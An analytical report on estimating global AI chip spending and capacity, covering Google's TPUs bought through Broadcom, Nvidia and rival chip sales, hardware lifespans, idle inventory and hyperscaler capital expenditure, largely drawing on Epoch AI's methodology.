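Broadcom turns Google's overall design for each TPU into a physical layout, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data therefore starts from Broadcom's revenue.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Some of that came from networking products, but its executives said that custom AI chips made up roughly 65% to 70%, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these chips were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

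In 2025 Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, so custom chips brought in about $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's share in three ways. First, Google's capital expenditure grew by roughly 75%, and if TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Second, if Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue, a share extrapolated from analysts' estimates, it spent about $12 billion. Third, analysts' direct estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

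Epoch AI's estimate is $12 billion to $13 billion. The upper end looks too high, because it would mean Google was Broadcom's only customer for custom chips, even though Meta had spent almost a billion dollars with Broadcom the year before.

An estimate of spending could stop here. The remaining steps convert the dollars into chips, and a mistake in them has little effect on the dollar figure.

### From dollars to chips

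Epoch AI works out what each version of the TPU costs to make by adding up its parts: the silicon that does the arithmetic, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the circuit board, power components and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI's central figure for Broadcom's margin is 60%, with a range of 50% to 65%. At 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The price would be $2,000 at 50% and about $2,860 at 65%. The evidence for the margin is mostly remarks to investors. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall 75% or so. In 2025 Broadcom said they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%.

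| TPU version | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–$1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| v5p | $2,300–$2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | $12,900 |
| v6e | $1,600–$1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| v7 | $4,600–$5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |

A semiconductor research firm's prices for the three older versions are close to these medians. The price of the v7, also called Ironwood, is more disputed. The same firm put it at $8,000, while other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000.

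The last step divides the revenue by an average price, weighted by how many of each version Broadcom was making. A quarterly table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026 lists 2.35 million TPUs from January to early November 2025, costing $10.3 billion in total. That is about $4,370 per chip, since 87% of them were v6e. At the same pace, the full year would come to 2.8 million chips and $12.3 billion.

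The table lists 2.2 million chips and $7.9 billion in spending for 2024. The 2025 pace was about 28% higher for chips, 55% higher for spending, and 3.5 times as high for computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google's Nvidia chips add about 1.2 million, for a total of about 5 million H100e (90% range: 4.25 million to 5.85 million), or roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

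### A revision of 36%, or of 3%

On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%. The same revision raised the estimated number of chips by only 5.28% and their estimated total cost by 2.73% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

The main reason was that experts told Epoch AI that Google's production switches quickly from one version to the next, so the v6e had replaced the v5e sooner than Epoch AI had assumed. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips, with a capacity of 73,000 H100e, or 246,000 v6e chips, with a capacity of 229,000 H100e. Broadcom's revenue limits how much Google can have spent, so a shift towards the v6e barely changes the estimated total cost but can triple the capacity per dollar. Epoch AI also lowered the top of its margin range from 70% to 65%, which slightly lowers the estimated price of each chip and slightly raises the estimated number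 of chips.

Anyone who estimated Google's spending by multiplying its capacity by a fixed price per H100e would also have raised the spending estimate by 36%, even though nothing had changed in Broadcom's accounts. Epoch AI still relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate the mix, so another large revision to its capacity estimate is quite possible.

### Google's price and Nvidia's price

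Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed 8% higher than the TPU v7's, but Epoch AI's table lists it at $37,000, about three times the price of the v7. The B200 costs about $6,400 to make and the v7 about $5,000, so nearly all of the price gap is margin. Nvidia's customers pay almost six times what the chip costs to make, while Google pays about 2.4 times.

Part of Nvidia's margin pays for designing its chips and writing their software. Google's own staff do much of that work for the TPU, and Google counts their salaries as research expenses rather than as part of the chip's price. The $12,000 therefore understates what a v7 costs Google, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. The same problem applies to Amazon, which owns the firm that designs its Trainium2. SemiAnalysis puts that chip's unit cost at about $4,000, for roughly two thirds of an H100's speed.

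The difference is large enough to distort an industry total. In the third quarter of 2025, TPUs made up 25% of the combined capacity of new TPUs and Nvidia chips, but only 8% of their combined cost. Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's sales in 2025, or about $10 billion of Nvidia's computing revenue between February and October. It spent a similar amount on TPUs in those months, yet over the year its Nvidia fleet grew by about 0.8 million H100e and its TPU fleet by 2.8 million.

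Those 2.8 million H100e of TPUs are worth about $5 billion at production cost, $12 billion to $13 billion at the price Google pays, or $41 billion at the B200's price per H100e. Only the second figure measures spending. The $41 billion is what a company without its own chip might have paid for the same capacity, so adding it to Nvidia's revenue would overstate total spending.

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* values each chip at the price its buyer pays, and describes this as a fair comparison as long as Google is the only direct customer for TPUs. The method compares spending fairly, but it does not reliably show how much compute buyers got. If Google replaced its Nvidia orders with TPUs of the same total speed, measured world spending would fall because Google pays less for TPUs, but capacity would stay the same.

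The $12 billion to $13 billion also leaves out servers, networks and buildings. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 600,000 TPU v7s, which cost Google about $7 billion. By the data centre figures given earlier, the facility, land and utility works for that gigawatt cost $12 billion, more than the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data says Google's total TPU-related capital expenditure was probably several times what it spent on the chips.

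### What an owned chip costs per hour

To compare an owned chip with a rented one, an estimator has to turn the purchase price into an hourly cost:

cost per hour of use = purchase price ÷ (years of life × 8,760 × share of hours in use)

Take an illustrative $40,000 for a chip with its share of the server and network, in use 80% of the time.

| Useful life | Hardware only | With financing at 8% |
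|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.90 | $2.21 |
| 4 years | $1.43 | $1.72 |
| 5 years | $1.14 | $1.43 |
| 6 years | $0.95 | $1.23 |

Idle time also raises the cost. If the chip is in use only 60% of the time, the hourly hardware cost, spread over five years, rises from $1.14 to $1.52. Electricity adds less, about 16 cents an hour for a chip that draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures don't include the cost of the building.

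Google's costs are probably lower than the table's. SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that a TPU v7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's margin. Epoch AI infers a cost of under $1 per H100e-hour for Google DeepMind. At that price, DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million H100e would cost less than $14 billion a year. OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025 on a fleet 10% larger. Comparing the two fleets by cost would therefore understate DeepMind's compute, putting it at little more than half of OpenAI's.

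A company that owns its hardware also records much of the cost as an expense long after the purchase. xAI spent $6 billion on its Colossus data centre in 2024. Spread over six years, that is $1 billion a year, and because the machines started up in September, Epoch AI estimates that only about $300 million counted as an expense in 2024.

### How long a chip lasts

Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts between three and six years. Spreading a chip's price over three years instead of six doubles its yearly cost. The dispute over lifespan is mainly about when owners will retire working chips, rather than when chips break. An owner may replace a working chip because a newer one would make better use of the same space and power.

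Chips may have short useful lives because newer ones improve so fast. If price-performance keeps growing by 45% a year, a three-year-old chip will compete with new ones that do three times as much per dollar. This competition has already lowered rents. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Power shortages could shorten lives further, since a megawatt of GB200s has about 3.6 times the capacity of a megawatt of A100s. An owner who can't get more electricity may do better to scrap the A100s. If chips do have short lives, companies that spread their cost over six years are understating their yearly costs and overstating their profits.

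But an old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, and electricity costs far less than the rents above. SemiAnalysis describes five-year cloud contracts as typical, and some of Meta's run for six. Demand for old chips has also held up. Epoch AI reports that prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and it assumes in its model of the cloud company CoreWeave that the company will retire no chips that year. It also assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its small 2022 fleet in 2023, but many of those chips were weaker.

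This evidence is indirect. Few H100s were more than four years old by the end of 2026, so there is no record yet of how long they last in practice. Rents rose during a shortage, so the rise is weak evidence about rents in 2029. A five-year contract protects the owner only if the tenant can keep paying.

How long the hardware lasts matters more to some owners than to others. Suppose a company bought an H100 at the start of 2023 for $40,000 installed and rented it out 80% of the time, at $3 an hour in the first year and $2.20 in the second. It would have taken in about $36,000 after two years, so even a three-year life would have been enough to recover the purchase price. A company that paid the same price but signed a long contract at $1.30 an hour in August 2025 would need 4.4 years at the same 80% rental rate. Most of the hardware belongs to recent buyers because the industry is growing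 so fast.

For Google, $12.5 billion of TPUs costs $4.2 billion a year over three years and $2.1 billion a year over six.

### Who uses Google's and Meta's chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 3.42 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. It isn't clear whether she meant half of the power, the money or the computing capacity.

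The cloud half doesn't all go to outside customers' own models. It also includes most business use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately, at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

| Use of Google's running chips, end of 2025 | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: rentals and other companies' models | 32.5% | 1.1 million |
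| Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 17.5% | 0.6 million |
| Internal: DeepMind research and consumer Gemini | 28.5% | 1.0 million |
| Internal: advertising, maps and other products | 21.5% | 0.7 million |

The 35% and 57% are informed guesses, and the 90% range for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%. One clue is the "Alphabet-level activities" line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is mostly shared AI research. This was $16.8 billion in 2025, almost 90% of OpenAI's R&D expense. Since Google's compute is cheaper, DeepMind could plausibly have had about 1 million H100e for research alone, but the line also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

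SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. Training would take up 80% of the internal half, leaving only a fifth of it for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else.

Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so the question is how it divided its chips between its AI laboratory and the recommender systems that choose the posts and advertisements people see. These systems are now large models that Meta trains on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta can easily justify giving them a large share of the chips.

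Meta said most of its 2025 capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this only loosely constrains how its AI spending was split between recommenders and other AI. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the budget was for AI, the other 30% counts as core business, so recommenders would have to account for only 21% of the budget, or 30% of the AI spending, to bring the core share to 51%. If 60% was for AI, they would have to account for only 11% of the budget, or 18% of the AI spending. The core share could also have been far above 51%. Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly even split relies partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast.

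Chips that run recommender systems should count toward a total for AI chips but not toward a total for developing frontier models. More than half of Google's fleet is excluded from the second total.

### TPUs for outsiders

Epoch AI assigns every TPU delivered through 2025 to Google. That year Google began arranging sales to other companies, and SemiAnalysis (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its plan to buy TPUs, the same week that Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, according to Parekh.

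*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. Broadcom shipped almost the same number of chips in the third quarter of 2025, but their capacity was 0.8 million H100e. The average chip in the 2026 quarter was slightly faster than a v7, probably because newer versions were included. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping one of them, the TPU 8i. At $12,000 each, the quarter's chips cost $9.6 billion, compared with $3.6 billion a year earlier.

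Broadcom now sells custom AI chips to several companies besides Google, so an estimator can no longer calculate Google's spending by subtracting one small customer's purchases from Broadcom's revenue. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the next quarter, more than in all of 2025. If 65% of that revenue still comes from custom chips, an error of ten percentage points in Google's share would change the estimate of its spending by $1.4 billion a quarter, compared with $1.3 billion for all of 2025.

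Outsiders may also pay more than Google does. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU v7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's target for 2026 was one gigawatt, or about 600,000 chips. If the order covers only that gigawatt, the price is $35,000 per chip, almost three times Google's. The order may instead cover more chips, or complete systems. CRN reports that Broadcom closed a $35 billion financing deal for Anthropic's gigawatt, close to the cost of an entire data centre of that size.

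Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay. If 15% of TPUs went to outside buyers at twice Google's price, the average would be 15% above what Google pays. Applying that average to Google's chips would overstate Google's spending. Using a separate price for each buyer would avoid this error.

Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than four times what Epoch AI thinks Google's own compute costs. The rent comes to $11 billion a year, almost as much as Google spent on TPUs in 2025.

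## Nvidia and its rivals: counting the chips sold

Broadcom's accounts cover Google's own chips, but most of the industry's chip money goes to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips shipped and two thirds of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia reports its AI revenue every quarter, so an estimator can get most of the world's spending on AI chips from one company's accounts and has to guess only when converting the dollars into chips.

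### Revenue divided by price

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's quarterly sales of each chip with a short formula:

chips sold = computing revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of sales ÷ its average price

Nvidia splits its data centre revenue into computing, which includes the chips, and networking equipment, such as cables and switches. Its financial year ends in late January, so financial year 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

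| Nvidia's financial year | Months | Data centre revenue | Computing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

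The first computing figure is partly a guess. Nvidia gave no explicit split for that year, so Epoch AI assumed that computing was 75% of the total. Computing revenue also includes some software and rented computing, about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI therefore counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware.

Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip, but its executives give many clues when they discuss quarterly results. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data centre revenue. In the next quarter they made up nearly 70% of computing revenue. By October 2025, two thirds of Blackwell sales came from the B300, an upgraded B200 with more memory. Nvidia also made weaker chips to comply with US limits on exports to China. These made up around 20% of sales until the US government banned them in October 2023. A later one, the H20, made up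 about 13% from February 2024 until a second ban in April 2025.

Dividing the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by a price of $37,000 per chip gives about 297,000 B200s. A B200 has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so these chips amount to 750,000 H100e. The same revenue from H100s at $28,000 each would represent 393,000 H100e. From H20s at $12,000 each, it would represent over 900,000 chips but only 137,000 H100e. A mistake about which chips Nvidia sold can therefore change the capacity estimate by a factor of several without changing the spending estimate.

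### What buyers paid per chip

Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so Epoch AI uses ranges drawn from press reports and analysts' estimates. The last column of this table divides the geometric mean of each range by the chip's H100e.

| Chip | Price range | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–$15,000 | 0.32 | $39,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–$35,000 | 1.00 | $31,000 |
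| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–$30,000 | 1.00 | $26,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–$15,000 | 0.15 | $82,000 |
| B200 | $33,000–$42,000 | 2.53 | $15,000 |
| B300 | $38,000–$49,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |

The H20 looks absurdly expensive here because H100e counts only peak arithmetic, which Nvidia had to cut heavily to satisfy the export rules.

Much of the uncertainty is about what a chip's price includes. Most Blackwells reach buyers in racks of 72, and SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Some of that money goes to other companies that make or assemble parts of the rack, and some counts as Nvidia's networking revenue, which was 18% of its data centre revenue in one 2025 quarter. Taking 18% off the rack price leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip, close to the $35,000 to $40,000 that Epoch AI inferred. Epoch AI then widened its range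 to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

Epoch AI based its estimate of the B300's price mostly on the B200's. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory, which costs Nvidia around $15 a gigabyte. If Nvidia keeps a 75% margin on the extra memory, the price rises by about $6,000. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for racks of B300s, but Apple isn't one of the giant buyers that get the best prices.

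### Checking the model against Nvidia's count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for sales outside China through October. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) for $100 billion. He also gave a figure of 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the usual count would be 3 million chips.

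| Through October 2025 | Huang | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Hopper revenue | $100 billion | $126 billion |
| Revenue per Hopper chip | $25,000 | about $30,000 |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million |

The Hopper counts agree fairly well, but the revenue doesn't. Huang may have rounded. If he rounded both the chip count and the revenue to a single digit, they fit any price between $21,000 and $43,000, so his disclosure is a weak check on the price. Some of the $126 billion may also not be revenue from Hopper chips, since it includes sales of complete servers and of the L40, a cheaper data centre chip that the model doesn't separate out. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, so the L40 probably explains only a small part of the gap. Epoch AI may also have credited too little revenue to A100s, Blackwells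 or software.

If the $126 billion is right and the price was $25,000, Nvidia sold 5 million Hoppers. Epoch AI thinks this is less likely, because Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million.

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap of about 15%. The model's 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million pieces of silicon, while Huang said 6 million, which is equivalent to 3 million chips. Even if every quarterly Blackwell figure in Epoch AI's table were at the top of its 90% range, the total would be 2.97 million chips. The ranges for these chips are therefore probably too narrow.

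Epoch AI may have credited Hoppers with revenue that came from Blackwells, since its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. But moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers, about $9 billion, would add only some 230,000 Blackwells, half of what is missing. Epoch AI may also have set the Blackwell price too high. Its counts and prices imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, or $39,000 per chip. The same revenue spread over 3 million chips is $33,000 per chip, the bottom of the range for the B200. Or Nvidia may have sold many B100s and standalone B200s, which cost less than the versions in racks.

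The missing 460,000 chips would add almost 1.2 million H100e of capacity if buyers paid less for the same chips, but less than that if the missing chips were B100s, which are slower. Epoch AI left the gap unresolved, which is reasonable for a world total because 1.2 million H100e is only about 6% of it.

None of this changes what buyers spent, because Nvidia reports the revenue. But adding up the cost column in Epoch AI's table understates spending on Hoppers. The table lists every Hopper at $25,000, although the model used higher prices to estimate how many were sold. The Hopper rows therefore total $108 billion, $18 billion less than the revenue Epoch AI started from.

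### AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

The other sellers disclose much less. In the table below, Nvidia's fourth-quarter figures are Epoch AI's spending estimates divided by its prices, and the AMD row stops in September.

| Chips sold in 2025 | Number | H100e | Cost | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 8.9 million | $153 billion | $17,000 |
| Huawei | 800,000 | 530,000 | $15 billion | $28,000 |
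| AMD (to September) | 310,000 | 470,000 | $4.7 billion | $10,000 |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 720,000 | $4.4 billion | $6,000 |
| Cambricon | 110,000 | 29,000 | $0.9 billion | $33,000 |

AMD makes the closest equivalent to Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI uses the same method for it. But AMD's AI chip revenue is hard to determine because the company reports it together with revenue from ordinary server processors. AMD said only that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, including over $1 billion in the second quarter. For 2025, Epoch AI had to guess their share. In the third quarter, for example, it assumed 40% to 53% of $4.34 billion, or $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. It then divided that revenue by chip prices, which range from about $10,000 for an older chip to $30,000 for the newest.

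Counting chips from buildings can be unreliable, as the estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 show. Epoch AI estimated that two large Amazon sites held about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. It guessed that these sites had 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. The midpoints of these ranges give a total of 1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's first published figure, from January 2026, was higher, at 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million.

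Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, but it still knows little about Amazon's older chips. Estimates for 2024 range from 200,000 to a million. It also leaves out the newer Trainium3, and says its Amazon estimates are the ones it trusts least.

The estimates for Huawei look at least as weak. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and relies on outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed. Epoch AI's 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e leaves out a serious rival estimate, since Bernstein's numbers come to only about 390,000.

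Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, has the best records, although it matters least to the total. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centres, a number it infers from their revenue. Dividing the data centre revenue by the remaining 110,000 chips gives an average price of about $8,500.

### About $190 billion of chips in 2025

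Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025, including Google's TPUs and with Amazon's chips corrected to Amazon's own count, are about $41 billion, $42 billion, $51 billion and $60 billion. The total is roughly $190 billion, excluding servers, networks and buildings. The same sources give $105 billion to $120 billion for 2024, depending on the price assumed for a Hopper, so spending on chips rose by roughly 60% to 80%.

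Epoch AI gives no range for the total cost of the chips. Most of its ranges for chip counts extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but the total cost should be more accurate because nearly 80% of it is Nvidia revenue. Even if the cost of all the other chips were off by that factor, the total would be between about $180 billion and $215 billion.

Capacity is less certain. Epoch AI says only that sales in 2025 were "over 10M" H100e, and the earlier figure of about 13 million follows from its estimate that the stock tripled to about 20 million. The number of chips is also about 20 million, so chips and H100e are easy to confuse. Both totals are still changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the data in January 2026, gave a stock of just over 15 million H100e.

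Epoch AI's count leaves out some chips. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own design, mostly early versions that are much slower than an H100. Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks all of these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The count also excludes Nvidia's gaming chips, which some researchers use for small jobs.

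Smuggled chips, by contrast, are already in the total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smuggling does change where the compute is. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

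Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but the error is small because nearly all the compute is new. The pre-2024 chips in its table come to about 1.6 million H100e, so scrapping all of them would lower the stock by only 8%.

### Why 3.3-fold became 2.5-fold

The additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Emberson's earlier figure was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That figure also measures the growth of additions, although the headline was about total capacity. According to the method note, the trend line runs through the quantities sold each quarter.

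The growth figures differ mainly because they cover different years. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year. The older figure was a fair average for its period, but anyone using it to forecast 2027 would be assuming another surge like the one after ChatGPT.

If annual additions grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. When growth in additions slows, the stock grows faster than additions for a while. In 2025 the stock tripled, while additions grew 2.7-fold. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will reach about 33 million H100e and the stock will reach 53 million, a 2.7-fold increase. The stock's growth would fall to 2.5-fold only after several years at that pace.

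Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the evidence was not statistically significant. Any slowdown could partly reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Chips that nobody has switched on

After a sale, someone still has to build the server, ship it and connect it. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery. By late 2025 the delay had fallen to weeks.

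Epoch AI's figures of 16 million or 12 million H100e running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold, are simply the stock of chips sold one or two quarters earlier. The lag matters so much because the stock grows so fast. If the stock triples every year, the share in operation is

share running = 1 ÷ 3^(lag in years)

This gives 76% for a lag of one quarter, 58% for two and 33% for a full year. Without market growth, the same lags would leave the stock unchanged.

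Applying an average lag to every chip can still give the wrong number of chips running. Epoch AI shows this with an extreme case in which two thirds of the chips wait a year in storage and the rest start up at once. If the stock is 20 million chips now and was 6.7 million a year earlier, a uniform lag of one year would give 6.7 million running. The true number would be a third of 20 million plus two thirds of 6.7 million, or about 11 million.

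Ed Zitron thinks the problem is much bigger than slow installation. In *Part Three*, an episode of his podcast, he argued that millions of Blackwells were sitting in warehouses (Zitron, 2025). He bases this on the power available to run them. According to *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, daily.dev's summary of one of his articles, data centres with only about 3 gigawatts of IT power came online in 2025, while Nvidia was selling chips years before anyone could plug them in. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia sold about 3.2 million Blackwells that year, which would need almost 7 gigawatts.

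There is good evidence that some chips were waiting to be installed. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said only that there may be "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", in a remark quoted on the investor Tunguz's blog. But he blamed a shortage of finished buildings, which is Zitron's point. Earlier that year, heat problems in the racks delayed many Blackwell installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers.

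Zitron's "millions" of idle chips are compatible with ordinary delays, at the slow end. With a lag of one quarter, about 1.2 million Blackwells would have been waiting at the end of 2025, and with two quarters about 2 million. With the two-quarter lag, the Blackwells already running would have drawn 2.9 gigawatts, almost exactly Zitron's figure for all new capacity. The dispute is over whether the idle chips waited for months or for years.

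The 3-gigawatt figure also looks too low as a world total. OpenAI alone reported 1.3 gigawatts of growth in 2025, and Amazon's main site for Anthropic had over 600 megawatts by late that year. That would leave about 1.1 gigawatts for Google, Meta, xAI and everyone else. The figure may cover only new buildings in the United States, which would leave out chips installed in existing buildings or abroad.

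Epoch AI makes a more general argument against a large, lasting stockpile. Companies might buy chips early to secure supply, but storing them becomes very expensive, and sales would eventually fall. Instead, sales kept growing. This is evidence against years of hoarding, but it doesn't rule out a stockpile that was still growing at the end of 2025.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 shows that working chips were scarce, but they would also be scarce if many others were stuck in storage. SemiAnalysis rejects claims that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 are running late, on the grounds that these claims come from forecasts that take every announcement at face value. The criticism is fair, but it concerns construction in 2026, and SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast.

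On balance, most of the missing capacity was probably waiting for installation, and Epoch AI's range of 12 million to 16 million H100e is a better guide than either the 20 million figure or the idea that chips bought years ago are still sitting in warehouses. The dispute matters less for annual spending, because buyers paid for the chips in 2025 whether or not they switched them on. A glut of stored chips would, however, reduce later orders.

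Existing lists of the machines in data centres are too incomplete to give a world total directly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the best-known catalogue of individual systems, and Epoch AI estimates that this kind of data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, such a catalogue would have found between 1.6 million and 3.2 million of them. It can describe the largest sites well, but if its total were multiplied by five or ten to estimate the world total, any error in the coverage estimate would make the result wrong by the same factor.

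## Hyperscaler capital spending: counting from the buyers' side

A few companies buy most of the world's AI hardware, and they publish their total capital expenditure every quarter. News reports often call that total "AI spending". For example, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives $745 billion as the AI spending expected for 2026. That figure was the top of the range of combined forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for all their long-lived assets, including warehouses, office buildings and ordinary servers.

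### Spending in 2025 and plans for 2026

The four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was about $410 billion. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review by the investor and consultant Charles Fitzgerald, puts it at $416 billion, 66% more than in 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from Microsoft's figure, which Epoch AI rounds to $110 billion instead of $118 billion.

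| | 2025 | July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Google | $91.5 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $416 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The figures for the 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By the end of September, the four hyperscalers had spent just over $515 billion. To meet their plans, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion, about as much as they spent in the third quarter. Amazon and Google have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027.

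At the midpoint of their plans, the four companies would spend 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI found that the capital expenditure of these companies and Oracle grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 66% to 78%. That is the steadiest growth rate in this field, but it covers only eleven quarters. Some of the growth in 2026 came from higher prices. Microsoft (2026) said that higher component prices had raised its spending between April and June, and 陆 (2026) mentions higher memory and storage costs in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese report on the company's next results.

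### Warehouses and ordinary servers

Amazon has the largest budget and the most spending unrelated to computing. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in capital spending in 2025. The other $38 billion went to the rest of the company, which includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. According to Platformonomics, the most common error in reading these accounts is attributing all of Amazon's spending to AWS.

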